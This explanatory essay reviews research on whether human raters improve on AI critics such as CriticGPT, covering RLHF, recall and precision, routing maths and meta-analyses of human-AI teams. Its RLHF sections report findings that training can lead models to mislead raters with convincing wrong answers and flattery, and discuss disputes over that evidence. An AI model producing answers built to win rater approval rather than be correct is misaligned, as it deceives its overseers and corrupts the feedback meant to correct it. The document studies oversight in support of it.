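# What human raters add as AI critics grow stronger

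## What it means for a human rater to add value to an AI critic

An AI critic is a language model that reads another model's output and points out errors in it. Developers pay human raters to judge model outputs for training or evaluation, and built critics to help them because raters miss many errors. Critics now often find more errors than the raters do, so it is no longer obvious what the rater contributes. A person working with a critic may judge better than the critic alone, or may mostly overrule it when it is right. Even if the person helps today, they may help less as critics improve.

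Some experiments on this question compare the human-AI team with a person working alone, and others compare it with the critic working alone. A team can easily outperform the person without outperforming the critic.

### How human ratings train a model

Human ratings enter training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes in three steps. First, developers collect human judgements on a set of outputs. For example, a rater might mark an answer right or wrong, or pick the better of two. Next, developers train a reward model to predict raters' judgements. Finally, they adjust the model they want to improve, called the policy in reinforcement learning, so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. They use a reward model because this last step needs scores for far more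 outputs than they could pay people to read.

A developer might want a correct program, for example, and experts with unlimited time could establish whether a program is correct. But an ordinary rater decides whether to approve it after looking at it for a few minutes, and training raises the approval that the reward model predicts. Training does little to remove errors that raters cannot see, and tends to produce more of them if they make answers more convincing. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, give misleading information and flattery as examples of what unreliable ratings can reward.

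### Why raters miss errors

RLHF relies on answers being easier to judge than to produce. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argue that this is becoming less true as models improve, and that even seasoned experts will lose the ability to tell reliably whether an output is correct.

One mundane reason is that developers often pay raters by the item, which rewards cutting corners, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Errors are also harder to spot in long outputs, where one false phrase can sit in a page of correct or generic text. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had people judge chatbot answers to medical questions, first as a whole and then section by section. Most of the longer answers that got the top overall mark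 contained at least one section with an error.

Human raters can miss many errors even when they have plenty of time. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors with no time limit. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each review, and they still missed many bugs. After reading the reviews, the researchers attributed this first to the contractors making fewer comments than the models did, then to gaps in their knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example), and last to the difficulty of the bugs. Raters are also subject to the ordinary quirks of human judgement. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal led from the UK AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal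 and colleagues mention anchoring, where an earlier number pulls a later estimate towards it, and satisficing, where people stop searching once they have something good enough.

A more worrying possibility is that training itself makes errors harder to see, though the evidence for this is disputed. Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers from a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading-comprehension questions and 18 on programs, while the model's real accuracy barely changed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) went through the code and found that the reward model was never given the story that the questions were about. The policy was given so little of the story that it could not have worked out the right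 answer in about 87% of cases. When they fixed this in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model with room for the full text, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The mechanism is therefore credible, but the size of the effect is unknown. Their criticism also addresses only the training, not the judging, which was poor even before RLHF. People who could run the code and write their own tests misjudged 31% of the programs from the pre-RLHF model.

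### What a critic does, and how to score one

A critic takes a question and an answer and returns a critique, typically a set of quotations from the answer with a comment on what is wrong with each. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, ChatGPT had written a Python function that was supposed to open files only inside one safe directory. The function checked whether the file's path began with that directory's name. Their critic, CriticGPT, pointed out that a user could bypass the check with a similarly named directory, and suggested a more robust test. Other critics return only a verdict or a score. Developers can also train a critic by RLHF, with raters scoring critiques instead of answers.

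Recall and precision describe how well a reviewer, human or machine, finds errors. Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer finds, and precision is the share of the reviewer's claimed errors that are real. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured both for a checker built on GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes in published AI papers. To measure precision, they examined by hand 316 mistakes that the checker claimed to have found, and 263 (83.2%) were real. The other 53 were hallucinated critiques, meaning claimed errors that do not exist. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real paper, so they planted 90 errors in copies of papers they had co-written. The checker found 60% of the planted errors.

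A critic that makes more complaints will catch more real errors (higher recall) but also invent more false ones (lower precision). McAleese and colleagues saw this tradeoff throughout their project.

Human raters and AI critics can also differ in recall (the share of real errors they find) while having similar precision (the share of their claimed errors that are real). Cecil and Freedman had GPT-5 check the same medical answers as their annotators, who were a mix of medical professionals, students in training and AI researchers. Medical experts and fact-checkers then settled the disputed sections. A single annotator had a precision of 75% to 87%, depending on which group settled the disputes, but found only about one error in five. GPT-5 had a precision of 90% and a recall of 71% to 80%. These figures somewhat overstate GPT-5's performance, because its own findings partly determined which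 sections the experts looked at. Fresh runs of GPT-5 and Google's Gemini had lower precision and recall, though their recall was still far above a single annotator's. GPT-5 also missed errors that the annotators caught.

When Cecil and Freedman scored GPT-5 in that study on only the sections where all the annotators agreed, its precision was 2%. The annotators had judged nearly everything it flagged there to be fine. If a comparison between people and critics uses ordinary raters' judgments as the answer key, it will count real errors that only the critic found as false positives.

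### Better than the human, or better than both

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of experiments on human-AI teams, distinguishes two kinds of success. Augmentation means the team does better than the human alone. Synergy, which AI oversight researchers usually call complementarity, means the team does better than either the human or the AI alone.

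Augmentation is very easy to achieve when the critic is stronger than the rater. A rater who copied every verdict from the critic without reading anything would achieve it, because the team would match the critic, which beats the unaided human. Yet the developer could drop that rater and lose nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues grant that augmentation is the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Otherwise, they say, one would just use the human or the AI, whichever is better. For someone who already has the critic and is deciding whether to pay for a rater too, only complementarity is evidence that the rater improves the judgement.

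There are also two separate gaps in ability. The gap between critic and human is the difference in how well they judge outputs. The gap between critic and policy is the difference in capability between the model that checks the output and the model that wrote it. Developers can more or less close the gap between critic and policy by starting both models from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training), as McAleese and colleagues did with CriticGPT and ChatGPT.

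Making a critic as capable as the policy does not settle what a human adds. The critic may share the policy's blind spots. If the policy is wrong about how a library function behaves, a critic with the same error will tend to let the mistake through, but a programmer who uses that library every day will catch it. However, checking is a different task from writing, so an equally capable critic might also catch nearly everything the policy gets wrong and leave the programmer with nothing to do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for shared blind spots. The errors of two models from different companies had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a model and a panel of people.

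A weak critic does not always need human help either, because it can be a useful judge of the policy's output even when it is very bad at the policy's task. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports an extreme case. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then a very old model, answered only 15.7% of the test questions correctly, yet the far stronger GPT-5.4 agreed with the verdict in 95.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's critiques. GPT-5.4's judgments were treated as the truth, so a mistake shared by both models would count as a success, but the contrast is too large for shared mistakes to explain much of it.

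A human rater may still add value to a critic that is much more accurate overall, because the critic can be wrong on some items that the rater gets right. The value of those items can be calculated.

### When overruling the AI pays

Suppose a human rater and an AI critic judge the same items separately, and each judgement is either right or wrong. Shi and colleagues define the opportunity, O, as the share of items that the human judges correctly and the AI wrongly, and the risk, R, as the share that the AI judges correctly and the human wrongly.

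Now take a rule that decides, item by item, whose judgement counts. This is routing, which some researchers call hybridisation. The best imaginable rule is an oracle router, which picks the correct judgement whenever either party has it. Its accuracy is the AI's accuracy plus O. No real rule can do this, because a real rule does not know who is right and has to go by signs such as the AI's confidence. It will hand the decision to the human on some share c of the opportunity, and each of those items is a gain over the AI alone. It will also hand the decision to the human on some share d of the risk, and each of those is a loss. Where both are right or both are wrong, the choice makes no difference. Compared with the AI alone, then, accuracy changes by

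cO − dR

and the human helps only if c/d is greater than R/O. Jain and colleagues state the same condition in words: routing can beat the AI only if people are more accurate than the AI on the items that they receive.

A rule that picked items at random would have c equal to d, so the change would be c(O − R). Since O − R is the human's accuracy minus the AI's, random routing to a weaker human always lowers accuracy. To raise accuracy, the rule has to separate the opportunity from the risk well enough that c/d exceeds R/O.

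In an invented example with 1,000 items, the rule has c = 1/2 and d = 1/6, so it captures half of the opportunity and wrongly overrides a sixth of the risk. In the second column, the AI has improved, but the human and the rule are only as good as before.

| | At first | After the AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 620 | 660 |
| Only the human right (opportunity) | 80 | 40 |
| Only the AI right (risk) | 180 | 240 |
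| Neither right | 120 | 60 |
| Human alone, correct | 700 | 700 |
| AI alone, correct | 800 | 900 |
| Team using the rule, correct | 810 | 880 |
| Oracle router, correct | 880 | 940 |

At first the rule gains 40 items and loses 30, so the team beats the AI alone by 10 items. This works because c/d is 3, which is higher than the R/O of 2.25. After the AI improves, the same rule gains 20 items and loses 40, so the team does worse than the AI alone by 20 items. R/O has risen to 6, while c/d is still 3. To break even while still capturing half of the opportunity, the rule would have to reduce wrongful overrides from a sixth of the risk to a twelfth.

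A researcher who compared this team only with the unaided human would see the benefit grow from 110 items to 180 and notice nothing wrong.

The opportunity shrinks because it can never exceed the AI's error rate. It equals that rate multiplied by the human's accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong, and that accuracy is 40% in both columns (80 of 200, then 40 of 100). The risk can never exceed the human's own error rate, which better AI doesn't lower. With a perfect AI, the opportunity would be zero and the risk would be 30% of all items. Measured values can still leave real room for humans to contribute. Shi and colleagues found an opportunity of 12.7% and a risk of 15.5% with one of their models.

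O depends on how much the human's errors overlap with the AI's, as well as on their overall accuracies. In the first column, if the human's errors were independent of the AI's, the human would be right on 70% of the AI's 200 mistakes, or 140 items. The example has only 80, because the same items tend to be hard for both. The more the errors overlap, the less there is to gain, even with an oracle router. According to *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human and AI reviewers of research papers flag largely different paragraphs. This is encouraging, but the flags need checking, because a paragraph that only the human flags belongs to the opportunity if the fault is real and to the risk if it isn't.

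The sum works most cleanly when the human and the AI judge separately. With assistance, the human sees some of the AI's work before judging and in effect does the routing themselves. This can turn out better than the sum allows, because a good hint may help a person solve one of the 120 items in the first column that neither would have got right alone. It can also turn out worse, because people may accept the AI's wrong judgements on items where they would have done better unaided, which is called over-reliance. Shi and colleagues point out that a rater's overall accuracy can rise while this happens. The assisted rater gets more items right where the AI was right and fewer where it was wrong, but only correct answers where the AI was wrong can improve on it.

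### A team can win on one measure and lose on the other

So far each judgement has been right or wrong, so a single accuracy figure has been enough. Finding errors in a long output is harder to score, because recall and precision can move in opposite directions.

In a second invented case, a set of programs has 100 real bugs. A critic makes 100 claims, of which 75 are real, so its recall and precision are both 75%. A rater strikes out 20 of the 25 hallucinated bugs, but also 5 of the real ones. The list now has 75 claims, 70 of them real, so precision has risen to 93% and recall has fallen to 70%. The rater can raise recall only by adding bugs that the critic missed.

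Whether the rater adds value depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The rater removed 20 false claims but also caused 5 more bugs to be missed, so the critic alone was better if a missed bug does more than four times the harm of a false claim. Researchers often combine the two numbers into one, the F1 score, which here rises from 0.75 to 0.80. But F1 gives missed bugs and false claims equal weight, and there is no general reason why they should be equally bad.

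In the CriticGPT experiments, humans working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and hallucinated fewer. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which balance between catching real bugs and avoiding hallucinated ones would produce the best policy. Finding out would require collecting separate training data at each balance and running RLHF on all of it, which they considered too expensive.

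## CriticGPT: code reviewers working with an AI critic

CriticGPT, which OpenAI announced in June 2024, was an AI critic for people who review code. Newer critics have overtaken it, but the experiment is still worth examining in detail. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's outputs, and nearly all the code came from ChatGPT's training data. McAleese and colleagues scored the critic alone as well as the reviewer and critic together, so their results help show what the person added.

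### Two forerunners from 2022

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a single OpenAI model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to point out flaws in such summaries. The model learnt both tasks by imitating examples that people had written.

They then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model and could click on one to copy it into their list and edit it. The summaries came from the model, people doing the task honestly, or people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

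Reviewers who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws. To check whether they were simply accepting false criticisms, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to assess the lists. Assisted reviewers had found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted reviewers. The writers considered 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted reviewers', so false criticisms alone don't explain the longer lists.

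Most of the gain came from reviewers copying the AI's critiques. Assisted reviewers copied about as many critiques as unassisted reviewers found for themselves, and edited only 15.3% of those. In an earlier trial, people also listed more flaws when they saw more critiques: 0.74 per summary with no help, 1.06 with four model critiques and 1.31 with eight. They took about six minutes each time.

These results all show augmentation, but they can't show complementarity because Saunders and colleagues did not run the same check on the model's critiques without a person. They also tried a different task, in which people chose the better of two answers, as raters often do in RLHF. Human-written critiques improved those choices, but the gains from model-written critiques were too small to distinguish from noise.

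People found fewer flaws in summaries written by larger models, but larger models were also better at finding flaws in their own summaries. At least on this task, the models' ability to criticise kept up with their ability to write something hard to criticise.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) compared people working with an AI assistant to the people alone and the assistant alone. The researchers, at Anthropic, gave people multiple-choice questions and an unreliable chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Some questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. Others came from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. People had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was too little time to read the story.

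| Share of questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the assistant, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |

A single person working with the assistant scored about ten points higher than the assistant alone on both tests, which is complementarity. But the experiment was small, with each human figure based on 100 questions and four people. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group for doing too well unaided, with scores of 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. This was reasonable because they wanted to study people who knew less than the model, but both of the excluded people outscored the average person working with the assistant.

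Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real rater would not. They could have learned from this when to trust the assistant, although their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

I think the more interesting limitation is what the people were actually contributing.

Much of the human advantage came from skilful prompting. Participants asked for definitions before asking for the answer, put each option to the assistant as a separate true-or-false question, and demanded quotations they could look up in the story. Bowman and colleagues suggest that developers could automate some of these strategies. The assistant alone would then score higher, and the human advantage would shrink.

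### Training a critic on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues wanted to train a critic by RLHF, with contractors rating its critiques. The critic was meant to catch bugs that people miss, but a contractor who can't see a bug can't tell that a critique has missed it.

The researchers therefore had contractors plant the bugs. A contractor took a program that ChatGPT had written, edited it to introduce a subtle error, and described the error as if they had caught it in code review. In one example, a function was supposed to create several separate empty lists. The contractor made it create several references to the same list, so editing one would change them all. Contractors could also run a critic on the altered code, and the researchers asked them to plant bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably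 harder to find, for both the research team and the critics.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one made from their own description of the bug. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- Did it point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain a nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint?
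- Did it contain a problem that does not exist?
- How concise was it, and how good was it overall?

Contractors agreed with each other more when they had a known bug to refer to. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that noisier ratings caused this.

They trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. This made CriticGPT cautious. On ChatGPT's natural errors, it made fewer false claims than ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic, but it could be less thorough.

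They therefore added a search step. The search forces the critic to begin a quotation from the code, samples four ways of continuing, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces another quotation from each. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

reward score + λ × number of quoted passages

where λ is a number that the developer chooses. A critique with one more comment beats a shorter one only if the extra comment lowers the reward score by less than λ. Raising λ therefore produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and contain more spurious claims. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave averages of two to five comments, and used the setting with four comments for most of their results.

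### Reviewers with a pre-filled form

The contractors typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each review. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline a task, which they did only 4% of the time.

When a contractor worked with CriticGPT, the review form came pre-filled with its comments. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones. They mostly filtered the critic's list and only occasionally found more bugs themselves.

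Contractors then rated the finished critiques without knowing who had written them, and nobody rated their own. One set of programs contained planted bugs, and a second contained natural errors that ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had caught.

On natural errors, the raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to an unaided contractor's in 62.8% of comparisons, and preferred the team's in 60.4%. If they had no preference, both figures would be 50%. On planted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to an unaided contractor's in more than 80% of comparisons.

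OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), makes these figures easy to misread. It states that people with help from CriticGPT outperform people without it 60% of the time. This is how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique to one by an unaided human, so it shows augmentation. The announcement also gives a figure of 63% for CriticGPT against ChatGPT, which is almost the same as the figure for CriticGPT against humans.

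None of these percentages compares the team with CriticGPT directly, but their results against unaided contractors allow an estimate. McAleese and colleagues summarise preferences with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, which assumes that odds multiply from one comparison to the next. CriticGPT's odds against an unaided contractor were 62.8 to 37.2, or 1.69, and the team's were 60.4 to 39.6, or 1.53. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of 1.11, so raters would prefer CriticGPT to the team about 52.5% of the time. Each of the original percentages has a standard error of over two points, so this is effectively a tie. Judging by the review of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, a tie is still better than teams usually do when the AI is stronger than the human.

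Human reviewers working with CriticGPT received overall ratings similar to CriticGPT's alone, but their critiques differed. A critique was comprehensive if it missed no clear and severe problem. The human-AI teams wrote comprehensive critiques more often than unaided humans did, but no more often than CriticGPT. They hallucinated bugs and raised nitpicks less often than CriticGPT, but more often than unaided humans.

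This is what we would expect if contractors mostly worked as a filter. People in other experiments have also added little where the AI falls short. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people gained from the assistance tested mainly by adopting correct suggestions.

### Whether the team beat the AI

Two descriptions of this experiment seem to contradict each other. McAleese and colleagues write that teams "move beyond the model-only Pareto frontier", but Jain and colleagues write that CriticGPT "could not help the human-AI team exceed the AI's own performance".

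The frontier is the curve that CriticGPT traces as λ changes, trading comprehensiveness against spurious claims. Code reviewers working with CriticGPT did better than this frontier, making fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT alone at the same level of comprehensiveness.

The invented case at the end of the last section shows how this can happen without the team finding more bugs. The critic found 75 of 100 real bugs and made 25 false claims, and the rater's deletions left 70 real bugs and 5 false claims. Suppose the critic alone would have found 55 real bugs with λ turned down until it made only 5 false claims. The team is then beyond the frontier, because it has 15 more real bugs for the same number of false claims, but it still has 5 fewer than the critic found at its longer setting.

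McAleese and colleagues' claim about the tradeoff between recall and precision is correct on their data for natural errors, and Jain and colleagues are correct about recall. The contractor added nothing for a developer who only wants to miss as few bugs as possible, but did help one who also wants to avoid penalising good code for imaginary bugs. That developer could not have got the same benefit just by making CriticGPT more cautious.

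The size of that gain calls for some caution, because contractors could run the code, whereas CriticGPT could only read it. Some of their advantage in filtering its claims may have come from testing them first, which a critic with the right tools could also do.

The other reason is that the people who judged which claims were spurious came from the same pool as the people who deleted them. If CriticGPT pointed out a real but obscure bug, one contractor might delete the comment because they didn't understand it, and another might mark it as a hallucination for the same reason. The deletion would then count as an improvement. Raters saw a description of the known bug in each program, so this should not have affected comments about that bug, but it could have affected the others.

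### Checking answers that a rater had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also tried a version of CriticGPT without the search step on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. Whenever the critic claimed to find a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

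The critic clearly found problems that raters had missed, and the researchers count hundreds of such errors. But the difference between 24% and 6% probably overstates how much a critique improves a person's judgement. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had claimed a problem, and these may have been worse than average. Some contractors may also have believed a false criticism, as OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinations.

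The contractors declined to lower the rating of the other 76% of answers. The critic had complained about every answer, so OpenAI would have lowered every rating if it had acted on the critic's complaints alone. If the contractors were mostly right, their filtering contributed a lot, but there was no independent check of how often they were right.

### How far the result reaches

The contractors may have added so few comments because the form already had some on it. A reviewer who sees four plausible comments may check those and stop. Some participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment noticed a similar danger, and found that asking for facts before an answer kept them from being primed to believe a false answer. In a more recent study by Shi and colleagues, an AI broke questions into parts and filled in most of the answers. Groups of raters with this assistance were right on 21.8% of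 the items that the AI got wrong, compared with 36.2% for unassisted groups. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison does not establish that the assistance caused the drop.

Contractors could instead write their own review before seeing the critic's comments, but McAleese and colleagues did not try this. They also do not report how many bugs the unaided contractors caught that CriticGPT missed, which would show how much there was to gain. The gain may have been small, because unaided contractors made few comments, but a reviewer with low recall can still find bugs that the critic misses.

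The natural errors do provide some evidence on this point. An earlier rater had caught every one of them, so people could find these bugs, and they were typically easier for people than the planted ones. Contractors therefore had a good chance to add what CriticGPT had missed, but the critiques they wrote with CriticGPT were no more comprehensive than those it wrote alone.

Better reviewers might have done more, and McAleese and colleagues say it is surely possible to find people who could outperform their models. They tested what they describe as a representative sample of the contractors who do this work, so their result applies to ordinary production raters.

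The programs were also short. The altered answers in the training data averaged about 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), perhaps a few dozen lines of code. Reviewers never had to work through several files, and the experiment did not cover bugs spread across many parts of a program. It's hard to say which way longer code would change the result, because a human might understand a large program's purpose better than CriticGPT but would also have much more to read.

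Most of the experiment measured the quality of critiques, but a good critique does not guarantee a correct judgement. McAleese and colleagues also tested judgement directly. For difficult programming-competition problems, they paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors saw a critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running any code. The critiques did not significantly help them choose correctly.

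This was a hard test for the critic. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get suitable solutions, but gave the critic only one attempt at each. They also used an early version of the critic, without the search step. Still, this test is the part of the study closest to the comparisons raters make in RLHF, and Saunders and colleagues had also found no clear benefit from model-written critiques when people compared answers.

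Finally, nobody trained a policy on the human-critic team's labels to see whether it wrote better code. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training, but they note that it might not, because a critic can remove some human biases from the labels while introducing new and consistent ones. Unrelated mistakes by different raters partly cancel out when a reward model learns from thousands of labels, but if a critic makes the same mistake every time and raters let it through, the reward model will learn it and the policy will learn to satisfy it.

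### Later critics

In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI said it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its process for labelling RLHF data. But in a December 2025 post on its alignment blog about a newer code reviewer, OpenAI described CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for deployment in practice. The newer reviewer can reason before it answers, look through a whole repository and run code. With these tools, GPT-5.1-Codex had higher recall and precision than GPT-5.

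CriticGPT's results already suggested that critics would keep improving. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs, and McAleese and colleagues estimated that training a model specifically as a critic reduced missed bugs as much as using roughly 30 times the pre-training compute would.

These improvements make the filtering that contractors did in 2024 less valuable. A critic with higher precision leaves fewer false claims to delete, and one that can run code can test some of its claims before a person sees them. The CriticGPT experiment can't show how quickly this value falls as critics improve, because it tested teams with only one critic.

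## What happens to human-AI teams when the AI is the stronger partner

Reviewers working with CriticGPT did about as well as CriticGPT alone. That was one experiment with one critic, but researchers in other fields have run many similar ones, in which people work with an AI to classify images, spot fake reviews or predict house prices. When the AI is more accurate than the people, the team usually does worse than the AI alone. It is less clear why, or whether a better-designed team could avoid this.

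### The average across 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that scored the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, each comparing one team with one baseline.

The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common unit called Hedges' g. This is the team's average score minus the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary between participants. A small correction removes an upward bias from the result. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.5 means the team scored 5 points below the baseline. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

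| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone, all experiments | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team against the better of the two, human stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Team against the better of the two, AI stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Team against human alone, AI stronger | +0.74 | 0.63 to 0.85 |

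On average, then, the teams achieved augmentation but not complementarity. In the last two rows, which are the relevant ones for a rater with a strong critic, people working with a stronger AI did much better than people alone but clearly worse than the AI alone.

The overall loss does not depend on any one study. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out each effect size, experiment and paper in turn, the average stayed between −0.28 and −0.19. They also tested for publication bias, the tendency to publish flattering results more often than unflattering ones. They found no sign of it in the comparison with the better party but some in the comparison with the human alone, so the +0.64 figure may be too high.

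Effects vary a lot around these averages, and about 98% of that variation reflects something other than sampling error, so an individual team with a stronger AI may still do better than the AI alone. The kind of task accounts for some of the variation. Teams did worse than the better party alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). When people wrote or made something, the average was positive (+0.19), though with only 34 effect sizes it could easily be zero. Marking answers right or wrong is the first kind of task, while writing a critique is closer to the second, which may partly explain why CriticGPT's reviewers tied.

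Showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference on average. This is discouraging for AI critics, since a critique is a kind of explanation. But a critique that quotes a faulty line of code gives the reviewer something specific to check, which not every explanation does. The review's search for experiments also ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so the review provides little evidence about teams with current language models.

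### Why a weaker judge might also trust badly

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. They illustrate this with two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). The AI was equally accurate on both, and the participants came from the same pool of online workers.

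| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling fake hotel reviews from real ones | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People using the AI scored four points lower on the hotel reviews than they would have by copying its answers, but on the birds they did better than both the AI and people working without it.

The AI was a set of prepared answers, so Cabrera and colleagues could decide where it would fail. Each participant judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only 2 of 5 items from one difficult group and 1 of 5 from another. For birds, the second difficult group was two similar species of woodpecker. The researchers told everyone with access to the AI that it was 90% accurate. They also warned some of these participants whenever an item came from a difficult group, for example that the AI was only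 20% accurate on items of that type. The team scores in the table are those of the participants who got the warnings.

The details only partly support the trust hypothesis. Participants who saw the AI's answers without warnings did worse on the woodpeckers than participants with no AI. They belonged to a group that could often tell the birds apart and was better at it than the AI, but they still accepted the AI's mistakes. The warnings prevented this over-reliance.

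On the hotel reviews, warnings did not significantly improve accuracy in the difficult groups. Cabrera and colleagues think participants knew the AI was probably wrong but did not know whether to override it. Yet each review was either real or fake, so participants could have beaten the AI by reversing its verdict in both difficult groups and accepting it everywhere else. This would have got 26 of the 30 items right, or 87%. People who were unsure of their own judgement made little use of the warnings. Most of their improvement came from the ordinary items, where they followed the AI more often.

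In a third task, participants could classify satellite images with about 90% accuracy unaided, far better than the AI. Neither the AI nor the warnings significantly improved their overall score. They already caught most of the AI's mistakes and had little left to gain.

The pattern across all the experiments also has a simpler explanation. In more than 95% of the teams that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the human made the final decision. Suppose people tend to keep their own opinion unless they feel unsure. If the human is stronger, the team will mostly use the better party's judgement, with a few helpful corrections from the AI. If the AI is stronger, the same habit will lead the human to overrule the better party repeatedly. Teams would then win in the first case and lose in the second even if strong and weak judges were equally good at knowing when to trust the AI.

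Vaccaro and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis, and average scores cannot distinguish it from this one. Developers need to select or train better raters if weak judges choose badly, but if the problem is that the weaker party always makes the final decision, they could change who makes it, for example by routing. Very few of the experiments tried anything similar. Three divided the work between human and AI in advance, and their average was positive (+0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to +0.87.

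### Most participants never learned whether they were right

People can hardly learn when to trust an AI if nobody tells them when it was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked how many of the same 74 papers gave participants a chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 items, no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 included conditions with such feedback, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

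The average team scored slightly above its better member with feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly below without it (g = −0.17). Berger and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.34, with a 95% credible interval from −0.01 to 0.69. Their Bayes factor of 2.36 is weak evidence that feedback has an effect, since the data are a little over twice as probable if it does as if it doesn't.

The evidence is stronger where the AI also explained its answers. Teams with both explanations and feedback averaged +0.30, while teams with explanations alone averaged −0.31, with a Bayes factor of 21. This may be because explanations make an AI more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people can discount bad explanations only after seeing some fail. However, the positive average comes from just 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from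 others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding the review's other variables to their analysis one at a time. The direction of the effect stayed the same, but they still describe the result as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

The hotel reviews are weak evidence that short sessions understate what people can learn. Among the participants who got warnings, accuracy rose by about 0.6 percentage points with each item. If that rise was steady, a team that averaged 69% over the session would have reached about 78% by the last item, above the AI's 73%. With around 25 participants, the estimate is too rough to establish that they overtook the AI, but an average over 30 items clearly combines people's first attempts with their more practiced ones.

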